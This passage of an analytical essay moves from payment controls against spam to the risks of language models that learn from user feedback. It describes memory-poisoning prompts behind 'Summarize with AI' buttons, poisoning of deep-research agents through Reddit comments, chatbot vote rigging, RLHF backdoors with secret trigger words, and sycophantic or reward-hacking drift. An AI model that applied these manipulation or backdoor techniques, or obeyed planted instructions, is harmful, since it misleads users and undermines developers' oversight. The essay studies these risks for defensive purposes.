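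Domains and web servers were even easier to replace. Levchenko and colleagues found that one Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains that spam advertised, but there were about 900 accredited registrars, and a domain could cost less than a dollar. Spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies or buy access to infected computers, which cost $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia.

### Why banks were harder to replace

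To find the banks, Levchenko and colleagues collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and sorted the shops behind them by affiliate programme. They concentrated on drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and the company that had issued their cards could identify the seller's bank. Of the thirteen banks in the records, three handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam. The estimate assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, and the test purchases revealed only two exceptions.

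Thousands of banks exist, but few would knowingly accept these programmes as customers, and opening a merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Several programmes changed banks in those months, but the researchers found only one bank they had not seen before.

Closing an account also takes money the seller has already earned. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. RX-Promotion took in about $1.1 million a month, so six months of holdbacks would be about $670,000. Its profit was roughly $180,000 a month. If all its sales went through one account and the bank kept the holdback, losing that account would cost it more than three months' profit, plus any sales it missed while looking for another bank.

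Evidence from test purchases is also harder to fake than the evidence filters rely on. Rustock's operators sent links to millions of junk domains to poison blacklists, and these made up about three-quarters of the domains that Levchenko and colleagues collected. A seller can't flood an investigator with junk bank accounts in the same way, because he gets the money only if the payment reaches a real account.

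### What happened when brand owners complained

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on counterfeit goods and prescription drugs, and brand owners began to use the card networks against spammers. An investigator bought a counterfeit product, and the card network identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act. A bank that did not act risked fines and, eventually, losing the right to offer merchant accounts.

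In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes through these changes. Over two years they placed 429 successful orders, and they obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened to their next order from the same programme, and did the same for accounts that had gone out of use without a complaint.

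| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sellers, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drug sellers, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software sellers, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software sellers, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

The complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks. The evidence that they drove drug sellers out of business is much weaker, because orders stopped slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Software sellers fared worse, although the 38% represents only six accounts.

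One software manufacturer did much of the damage to those sellers. It complained about every programme that sold pirated software and pursued each new account the programmes opened, so even banks used to risky customers had little reason to accept them. By the end of 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum was reporting that all such programmes had closed. The complaints may not have been the only cause, because a Latvian bank that several of the programmes used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

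Drug sellers had a larger and more profitable market and faced a less thorough campaign, but they still suffered. "Visa is burning us with napalm," one advertiser wrote in March 2012.

The sellers adapted, partly by screening their own customers. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and others demanded identity documents or refused cards from banks that investigators had used. These checks made test purchases harder but also put off real customers. After one programme began asking for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers disguised their business from the card networks. In 2010, nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 almost 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries.

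### How much credit the filters deserve

None of these studies shows that payment controls did more than filters. *Priceless* tracked merchant accounts and orders, but did not measure how much payment controls reduced the spam people received. It does show that a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could cost a seller far more. That is a good reason to make test purchases, but it doesn't show which defence mattered most.

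Kanich and colleagues also collected evidence that favours filters. They had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, none reached a Hotmail inbox, and one in 760 got past a commercial filter at their university. If every recipient had been behind a filter as good as Gmail's, only about 24,000 of the 348 million emails would have reached an inbox. Nearly half of those would have had to lead to a visit to account for the 10,522 visits the site received. Most of the visitors therefore probably had weaker filters or none.

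This was a short test of one campaign, and the researchers cautioned against using it to rank email providers. But it suggests that Storm made its money largely from people without good filters. If everyone had used a good filter, $r$ might have fallen so low that even a spammer with his own botnet would have struggled to cover his costs. Filters can therefore also make spam unprofitable if enough people have them, because once $rkv$ is smaller than $c$, sending more messages only increases the loss.

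Much malicious email also doesn't depend on a merchant account. In two other Storm campaigns, the researchers intercepted about 120 million emails meant to trick people into installing the botnet's software, disguised as an electronic postcard. They substituted a harmless program, and 541 computers ran it. They estimated that the full campaigns could have added 3,500 to 8,500 computers to the botnet each day. Phishers steal passwords, and people who send "stock spam" talk up shares they already own and then sell them. Shutting down a pharmacy's account hurts such senders only if they also depend on income from pill sales.

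The pressure on payments did not end spam either. In June 2012, after the complaints had begun, Stefan Savage, one of the researchers on all four studies, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the market for spam-advertised drugs was "not even close to being saturated". In August 2026 Google was still citing a figure of nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, at Gmail alone, though it had used the same per-minute number since at least 2022. A 2008 estimate put spam worldwide at more than 120 billion emails a day. The two figures cover different things, so they can't establish a trend, but some people evidently still find spam worth sending. Most people now see little of it, and the filters deserve most of the credit for that.

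The two kinds of defence can support each other. Google (2015) reported that it had studied the supplies criminals need to register accounts in bulk, and had used what it learned to make Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. Higher account prices raise the cost of both sending spam and using fake accounts to vote "not spam", so an economic measure like this protects a filter's training data even if it never stops a sale.

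### What a payment chokepoint requires

Payment controls worked best against sellers of pirated software, partly because the sellers had to collect money from the public and only a few institutions could process it for them. The software manufacturer also had standing to complain and was willing to keep complaining.

Other businesses meet the first two conditions without sending any spam. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied "booters", paid services that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Pressure on the payment system made accepting payments riskier for booters and limited what they could do.

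The second condition depends on which payment methods customers are willing to use. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that some sellers who lost their card processing tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, and that by all accounts these attempts failed. Cryptocurrency has since become much easier to use, so a similar seller might do better today. The buyer's motives also matter, because a customer who finds Bitcoin awkward can shop elsewhere, while a company whose files a criminal has locked may have to learn how to use it.

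Only a brand's owner could complain that a shop had no right to sell that brand, so sellers could easily avoid complaints by changing what they sold. Two programmes that sold pirated software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products, continued to pirate everyone else's, and so kept their banks. Some drug sellers switched from Viagra to its generic equivalent, sildenafil, hoping to remove the trademark holder's grounds for complaint. Herbal remedies were even harder to challenge because the law barely regulated them.

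Payment controls can't stop attackers who aren't collecting money. The 4chan users who left one-star ratings for CNN's app had no merchant account to close, and someone who manipulated a language model for political reasons or for fun wouldn't have one either.

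## The dispute over letting user data change a model's weights

Some AI safety researchers think that training a language model on its users' behaviour creates problems that spam filters never had. A spam filter only sorts mail, so someone who poisons it makes it misfile mail. A language model uses the same weights to write code, discuss medicines and refuse to help with crimes. If these researchers are right, Gmail's good record gives little assurance that language models can safely learn from their users.

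Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks continuing to discard what models could learn from their users is the greater waste. Both sides call this kind of learning "continual learning."

### How a safety test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) begins with how developers test models today. They train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. A government institute that checks the model for dangerous abilities gets the same fixed model that the public will use, so its report stays valid until the next version comes out. The essay then describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. Six months after release, its weights are different from the ones the testers examined.

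The argument has five steps:

1. A test before release measures one particular set of weights.
2. Learning from users changes those weights.
3. The model's safety training sits in the same weights, and nothing shields it from the changes.
4. Learning from users can therefore weaken the model's refusals without anyone updating the test report.
5. Once a harmful pattern is in the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably.

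The worry about safety training is based on catastrophic forgetting, a well-known fault of neural networks in which new learning overwrites old. A model that can forget a useful skill can presumably also forget to refuse. The claim about removal is based on a comparison with a stored document, which someone can delete. That comparison leaves out the option of restoring an earlier saved version of the model, though this would also discard anything useful the model had learned since.

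Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), put the problem in symbols. Let $z$ stand for everything a system carries over from its past, including the conversation so far, its stored notes and its weights. The probability that it gives output $y$ to input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid z, x).$$

A developer who tests enough inputs on a model with fixed weights learns how it will behave for everybody. If the weights change with use, the same question can get a different answer next month, and a test at release covers only the weights the model started with.

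Ideally, developers would retest a model after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when changes are frequent and differ from user to user. The researcher Stephanie Chan raised the problem of cost in a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* In the February 2026 version of the slides, Chan wrote that current tests are too expensive to run continually, and that developers cannot keep repeating the reinforcement learning they use to align a model. Cursor has since shown that a company can repeat a modest round of reinforcement learning and testing several times a day, at least for a coding agent and with tests it chose itself.

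Another drawback of frequent testing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that a model which learns from its conversations also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. A developer can keep its own test conversations out of the training data, but may not recognise those of outside testers who use the public version.

### Drift without an attacker

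A model could become less safe this way even if all its users were honest. In one of the essay's scenarios, CodeBot refuses to help attack some software, and the user objects that she is a security professional who needs the attack for an authorised test. Users who say this are often telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, giving way after an objection will usually be rewarded, and after thousands of such conversations the model will refuse less often. The original test of its refusals will then no longer reflect how it behaves.

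The feedback is genuine, so better detection of fake feedback wouldn't help. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a good reason and 5 are lying. All 100 are happier with an answer, so each answer earns a positive reward and the policy gradient makes compliance more likely. The people whom the 5 go on to harm never see the conversation and can't rate it. Spam and fraud filters have an advantage because many of their labels come from victims. Recipients report spam, and payments are usually disputed by the people who were robbed.

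The scenario is hypothetical. The closest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but flattery is a different fault from helping with a break-in and is much easier to notice.

Drift could also add abilities. CodeBot might learn a lot about exploiting software flaws by helping security researchers with legitimate work. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. They treat accidental drift and deliberate manipulation as separate causes of the same failures. An attacker could, for instance, gradually shift what the model will answer by sending a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions.

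### Who makes the last change

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026), a series of six posts on the forum LessWrong, focuses more on the order in which changes are made to a model. Today a developer adds safety training near the end and tests the result, and nobody alters the weights after deployment. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this the last-mover advantage. If a model keeps learning in use, its users make the last change.

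Learning from user data would undermine the filtering of training data. Some developers remove dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it, but a model that learns in use could pick it up from a customer. A malicious customer could also supply it one example at a time. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can scan the whole dataset before training starts, but they have much less to compare when examples arrive gradually. The focused attack on SpamBayes posed a similar difficulty because its emails looked like ordinary spam.

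Developers would also lose control over what the training rewards. They can choose training tasks that avoid encouraging bad habits, but a model that learns on the job gets better at whatever the job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare such a model to lawyers who bill by the hour, who may become less honest about their time, and to salespeople, who often get better at manipulation. They also cite a published experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

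The argument is strongest when weights change between tests. A developer that releases updates in batches can add a little safety training to each batch and test it before release, so the developer again makes the last change to the weights. Subramani and colleagues suggest something similar. They also think the risk is much smaller if people can read what the model has learned and if updates are bounded, meaning that they can move the model only a limited distance from the version the developer tested. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model with unbounded, unreadable updates, though open models of this kind could pressure competitors to follow.

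The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, favors agents that keep what they learn in text files that people can edit. It expresses the hope that an early lead for text would last, since developers would build tools around it and then find it hard to switch. It acknowledges that the leading method of learning through text alone, in which a second model rewrites the first one's instructions, does not yet match reinforcement learning on the weights.

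### The case for learning from use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel observes that models improve fastest at tasks that a company can simulate and repeat before release. A thousand copies of a coding agent can attempt the same problem in identical surroundings, and a program can check the results. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election that way, and it may take months to find out whether a business decision was good. The information a model would need for such work therefore appears only when people use the model and reveal what they want, how their organisation operates and which mistakes the model tends to make there.

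Most of that information now disappears when a session ends. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, which does little to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

He doubts that written notes can fill the gap. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. The analogy suits physical skills better than office work, where much of what a newcomer needs to know, such as who approves an invoice, is easy to write down. Still, it fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, in which the model improved with training but not with reading past conversations.

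If notes lose too much, a model might instead keep the full record in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Patel objects that this takes too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token it reads. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes taken up by its weights, which hold what it learned from 15 trillion tokens. Patel acknowledges that newer designs need less memory per token, but he thinks lasting knowledge has to be compressed into the weights.

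One method he discusses is on-policy self-distillation. Let $c$ be the record of a long session and $x$ a new problem. Training adjusts the weights until

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \approx p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, c).$$

The new model then answers roughly as the old one would have with the whole session in its context. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs-up, and pass what it learned into the model that everybody uses. The procedure has no built-in way to tell good lessons from bad ones, so if a user has filled $c$ with false or malicious material, the new weights will reproduce its effects too.

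Patel acknowledges this danger. He writes that almost all current alignment techniques are meant for frozen weights, and asks how a company would stop users from planting backdoors in a shared model. He compares the problem to that of parents, who can only hope they have given their children enough sense to cope with the bad ideas they will meet in the world.

Patel also agrees with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that testing a model before release will stop being very informative. He concludes that governments should not fix safety rules now, because they would base them on release, which is about to lose its importance. If they want inspections, he suggests monthly or quarterly ones. The Initiative proposes limits on how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, along with logs of what it learned and continuous monitoring by regulators. It admits that none of these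 ideas is fully developed. Patel's alternative also has gaps, since on Cursor's five-hour cycle a quarterly inspector could see only one version out of more than 400.

The two sides differ more over what to do in the meantime, which Patel expects competition to decide. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. If models learned mainly from use, a company that waited that long would give up four months of learning to its rivals. Patel expects companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

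### Whether a long context would be enough

Weight updates may not be needed, although both sides assume that they are and that this is why they are coming. Patel reports the argument against that assumption. Models already learn within a session and are getting better at it. Context windows have grown and could keep growing. If six months of experience fitted into one context window, a model could know as much about a workplace as an established employee without any change to its weights.

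Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented much of this argument when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and that a coding agent can read in one go a body of code that a new employee would take months to understand. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but thought that it and existing training methods might be enough for AI systems to match a "country of geniuses in a data center". Transformer reported similar opinions from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that models could transform society without it.

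Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. He added that models perform worse when their contexts are very long. Amodei called that an engineering problem. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

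If Amodei is right about context, developers could leave the weights frozen, which would keep test results valid for longer. Users could still manipulate a model through its context, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that safety behaviour already weakens in some long conversations. But that effect ends with the session unless the system saves it in its notes, which are easier to correct than weights.

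### The facts in dispute

The danger of weight updates depends partly on who has a reason to attack them. Spammers poisoned filters because delivered mail earned them money. It is less clear who would profit from altering a model, or how much they would pay to do it. If few people would profit, most of the danger comes from honest users like CodeBot's security professional, and measures against fake accounts would do little to reduce it.

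The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs matters just as much. The volume of requests to Cursor's Tab model dilutes each person's influence. Patel considers this dependence on volume a weakness and wants models that can learn from a single session. Such models would probably give each dishonest session more influence too. Even with current methods, volume protects a model only if the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the size of the training set.

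A hundred advertisements containing the word "scaffolding" mainly damaged the filter's score for that word, but nobody can determine in the same way what a hundred conversations about one subject would do to a model's behaviour on others. How many users are affected depends on the design. A company could contain the damage by giving each customer a separately trained copy, but Patel calculates that running a fully separate copy for one person could take more than 100 times as much computing power per answer. Large organisations could afford their own copies, and everyone else would probably share.

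The Oxford essay's comparison with a deleted document assumes that a bad lesson is hard to remove from a model's weights. How much that difficulty matters depends on how soon someone notices the lesson and whether the developer has kept a clean copy of the weights to restore.

Finally, the two sides disagree about how well safeguards would work. Filter engineers can rely on a fixed test set because whether a given email is spam seldom changes. But the right response to CodeBot's security professional depends on whether she is telling the truth, which a test written in advance can't establish.

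## Who would manipulate a learning language model, and for what gain

Whether anybody would bother to poison a language model's training depends on a simple rule: an attack pays when the expected gain exceeds the cost of accounts, effort and risk. If an attack raises the chance of some outcome by $\Delta p$, and the outcome is worth $G$ to the attacker, it pays when

$$\Delta p\,G > C + F,$$

where $C$ is what he spends on accounts and effort, and $F$ is the loss he expects from detection, such as a ban or a lawsuit.

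Castle, a company that sells bot detection, applies similar reasoning to people who bet on online rankings. A campaign that raises the chance of winning a bet from 20% to 70% can be a good investment, even without guaranteeing a win, if the extra 50 percentage points are worth more than the fake accounts cost.

### What a shared model changes

Someone who poisons a shared model can reach everyone who uses it with one successful update, whereas a spammer has to send a message to every inbox. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and 10,000 of them ask it each month which invoicing program to buy. If a poisoned update leads 5% of those 10,000 to choose a particular program, and each sale brings $50 in profit, the seller gains $25,000 a month for as long as the change lasts.

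The seller can't count on that money, though. He may not know whether the developer trains on ratings, which ratings it throws away, or when the next version will come out. If he puts his chance of success at 2%, the expected gain falls to $500 a month. He will also struggle to tell whether the attack worked, because a new version differs from the old one for many reasons. A spammer, by contrast, can send a message to his own account and see which folder it lands in.

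Faster updates would remove some of this protection. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, an attacker could submit feedback in the morning, test the new version in the afternoon and adjust his approach the next day. Short cycles would also help attackers who face a deadline, such as an election.

### Firms that want to be recommended

Companies with something to sell have an obvious motive, and Microsoft has caught some of them acting on it. In February 2026 its security researchers reported on the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites, which open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some companies had followed the request for a summary with an instruction to remember them as a trusted source, or to recommend them first. If this worked, the assistant saved the instruction in its stored notes, or memory.

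Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one of them sold security products. They didn't need much skill, because anyone can download ready-made code for the buttons, which its makers market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

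These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the instructions or whether anybody bought anything as a result, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce the effect on its own assistant, Copilot. But the count came from links in emails, so it probably missed many buttons on web pages.

The prompts targeted the assistants' memory, not the models' weights. Each one could affect only the person who clicked, who could then find the note in the assistant's settings and delete it. The study is therefore weak evidence about poisoned training, but it is good evidence that ordinary businesses are willing to manipulate an assistant when a plugin makes it easy and the risk seems small.

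The two kinds of attack could become connected if a developer trained on these conversations, because the planted instruction would look like the user's own request. Patel's self-distillation method would be especially vulnerable because it trains the effects of a whole session into the weights.

Firms can also plant recommendations in pages that assistants read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web many times and then write a report. Questions on the same topic often led the agents to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. In a simulation, the researchers added about 13 words to the search result for one such page. The name they promoted then appeared in 22% to 37% of the reports, depending on which of three open-source agents wrote them. One report recommended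 a restaurant in Austin that did not exist, citing its authentic Mexican food.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. This attack doesn't change the weights either, and it stops working once a moderator deletes the comment. But it gives sellers most of what they would want from a poisoned update, and sooner, so as long as it works, few of them have much reason to attempt anything harder.

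A recommendation is worth more to a seller when the assistant can act on it, as OpenAI's Dots can, since they are agents that can make purchases. Someone who reads a biased recommendation may still compare prices or ask a friend, but an agent told to buy printer paper may just buy the recommended one. In the invoicing example, if 50% of people ended up with the recommended program instead of 5%, the seller's gain would rise to $250,000 a month at no extra cost.

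### States and political groups

A government can pay for an attack that never earns money. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

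Some of the material reaches chatbots' users. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in chatbots' answers, in Wikipedia's sources, and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

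The 33% figure comes from questions about claims the network was spreading, so it is weak evidence about chatbots' answers in general. It also doesn't show that the articles changed any model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda article and repeat it without any change to its weights, especially if hardly anyone else has written about the claim. Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", while the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the articles as entering training data. An audit of the chatbots' answers can't easily distinguish retrieval from training.

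An organisation that can publish 10,000 articles a day could presumably also run accounts that give feedback by rating a model's answers. Delay would probably deter it less than it deters a seller, because a slight bias in the model's answers about Ukraine would still be useful a year later.

### What rigged leaderboards reveal about cost

Researchers have worked out the price of false votes in most detail for Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals their names. Arena gives each model $i$ a rating $Q_i$, choosing the ratings so that the formula

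$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_i-Q_j)/s}}$$

fits the votes as closely as possible, where $s$ sets the scale.

A high rank on Arena is good advertising for an AI company, and Arena also sells these companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

To rig the ranking, an attacker first has to recognise which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier based on word counts could often do this with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated attacks using Arena's past votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first place took 3,127 false votes. It also took about 206,000 conversations, because the attacker had to keep asking questions until Arena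 happened to pick his model. The cost of such an attack is

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number that one account can take before it runs into a limit, and $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the one-off cost of building the classifier.

Without defences, one account would be enough and the attack would cost about $440. Arena did have defences, such as bot detection and limits on each account, and it worked with the researchers to add more. Some proposed measures would in theory be very effective. For example, if Arena refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 conversations. A model's own developer could avoid most of this expense by logging everything its model writes and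 looking up the answers in the log.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. Any one model appears in only about 1% of conversations, but the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can move the attacker's model up or down. By using every conversation, they could raise a model's rank in simulation with only hundreds of rigged votes. Close rankings are fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top.

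Some people with no connection to AI companies also have a reason to cheat. Castle points to a market on the betting site Polymarket about which company will have the best model at the end of 2026. Arena's ranking at noon on 31 December will settle it. Something similar may already have happened in music. In June 2026, a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart after bettors on another site, Kalshi, had given it about a 2.5% chance of reaching number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets. Nobody has proved that a bettor was behind the streams, but if one was, the fraud only had to go unnoticed for a few days.

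Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated it and made at least $10,000 from bets. Arena disputed this, and it is unclear who is right.

Preference tuning also uses votes for one of two answers, so much of the cost formula would apply to false ratings inside a chatbot. The main difference is that the Arena attacker can look up his model's rank and stop when he has done enough, while someone corrupting a developer's training data has no public scoreboard to check.

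### Criminals and competitors

A criminal who wants help with a scam has little reason to retrain a model. He needs one useful answer, and he may be able to get it by rewording his question or using an open model with its safeguards removed. If he weakened the refusals of a shared model, he would do all the work, and other criminals who use the model would benefit without doing any.

Getting a model to suggest insecure code is a more plausible goal. If a popular coding assistant learned to suggest a login routine with a subtle flaw, thousands of programs might contain it, and for a while only the attacker would know where to look. Some attackers are patient enough to attempt this. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of useful contributions, which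 had persuaded the program's maintainer to trust Jia Tan with new releases. Jia Tan altered the software directly, but someone who poisoned a coding assistant would have less control, because programmers would have to accept the flawed suggestions and miss the flaw in testing.

A seller might manipulate a model to make a rival look worse, for example by voting down answers that recommend the rival's product. The closest evidence is the hotel study by Mayzlin and colleagues, which found signs that small independent hotels were posting bad reviews of their neighbours.

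AI companies could also try to damage each other's models or rankings. In the Arena simulation, pushing the top model down to second place took only 557 votes. But if a company sabotaged one rival, all its other rivals would benefit too, and it would have far more to lose than a small hotel if an employee revealed the sabotage.

### Pranksters and people protecting their work

Some people will attack a model for fun. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. It was meant to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack.

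Many of Tay's offensive tweets came from people who told it to repeat whatever they typed. That requires no learning, although it is not publicly known whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had picked up. So although Tay is famous as a model corrupted by its users, the episode is better evidence of the attackers' motives. They made no money from it, and their reward was seeing the result in public within minutes. A prankster who had to rate answers for months with no visible effect would probably give up.

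People who object to AI companies using their work have a more lasting motive. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists. It makes small changes to images so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations and might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The researchers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed images more expensive. These artists gain if AI companies stop using their pictures, even if no model ever breaks.

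Nightshade alters published images, so it doesn't poison feedback. Programmers who resented a company for training on their sessions could try something similar by accepting bad suggestions, but this would fill their own projects with bad code.

### Which attackers a defender could reach

Payment controls worked against spam when sellers had to collect money from the public and someone could identify their banks. Some potential attackers on language models meet these conditions much more closely than others.

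| Attacker | Must collect money? | Can a defender identify them? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms promoting products | Yes, from customers | Usually, because the planted text names them |
| People betting on rankings | Yes, from a betting site | Possibly, through the site's records |
| Competitors | Only through their ordinary sales | Seldom, because several rivals may benefit |
| Criminals planting insecure code | Often, from victims | Rarely |
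| States and political groups | No | Sometimes, but they may be out of legal reach |
| Pranksters | No | Rarely |
| People protecting their work | No | Sometimes, if they protest openly |

Firms that promote products are the easiest to deter, because they have customers and a reputation to lose and can't advertise themselves anonymously. A regulator or an AI company could identify the 31 companies in Microsoft's study if it wanted to act against them.

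But the company that a planted recommendation favours may not have planted it. Bursztein described attackers who bought fake engagement for innocent people's content to get those people punished, and Castle notes that there is no evidence the singer in the Spotify case had any part in the fake streams. If developers penalised every product that received suspiciously favourable ratings, some firms would plant such ratings for their competitors' products.

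Against pranksters, protesters and governments, who collect no money, a developer has to make poisoning harder or limit the damage it can do.

### The missing case

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone poisoning the feedback used to train a production language model. Tay comes closest, but it is unclear how much the model had learned. OpenAI's sycophantic update and Cursor's reward hacks involved real feedback, but neither company blamed an attacker.

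The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Until recently few language models learned from their users, so attackers had few targets, and they had easier ways to get what they wanted. A successful attack might also stay hidden, as Kaspersky's delayed backdoor did, or the developer might discover it and not disclose it.

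## How many poisoned examples it takes

Suppose a chatbot company trains its next model on 10 million ratings from users. If an attacker has to supply 5% of the ratings to poison the model, he needs 500,000 false ones, or 50 million once the company collects a billion. But if a few hundred false ratings are enough no matter how many honest ones there are, a larger user base doesn't protect the company.

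The poison share is the fraction of the training data that an attacker supplies, and the poison count is the number of examples. For years researchers mostly reported shares, like the 1% that crippled SpamBayes. Several experiments since 2025 suggest that the count matters more, although in most of them the attacker had much more control over the training data than a user who clicks thumbs-up.

### Early experiments with false ratings

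In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest rater working for a developer. The rater writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The goal is to plant a backdoor, so that the finished model behaves safely until someone types the secret word and then answers anything. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack with a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and models of 7 and 13 billion weights.

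A reward model first learned to imitate the raters, and reinforcement learning then used its scores to train the chatbot. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the secret word from 75% to 44%. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt, because the attacker couldn't rate the answers it wrote during reinforcement learning. The backdoor appeared only when he had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100). Poisoning 3% was enough if he targeted a single topic or if the reinforcement learning went through the data twice.

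Rando and Tramèr called this kind of training surprisingly robust to poisoning, and suggested that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. They found that two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts. The datasets were also all the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. To separate their effects, an experiment had to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and change the amount of clean data.

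### What 250 documents did

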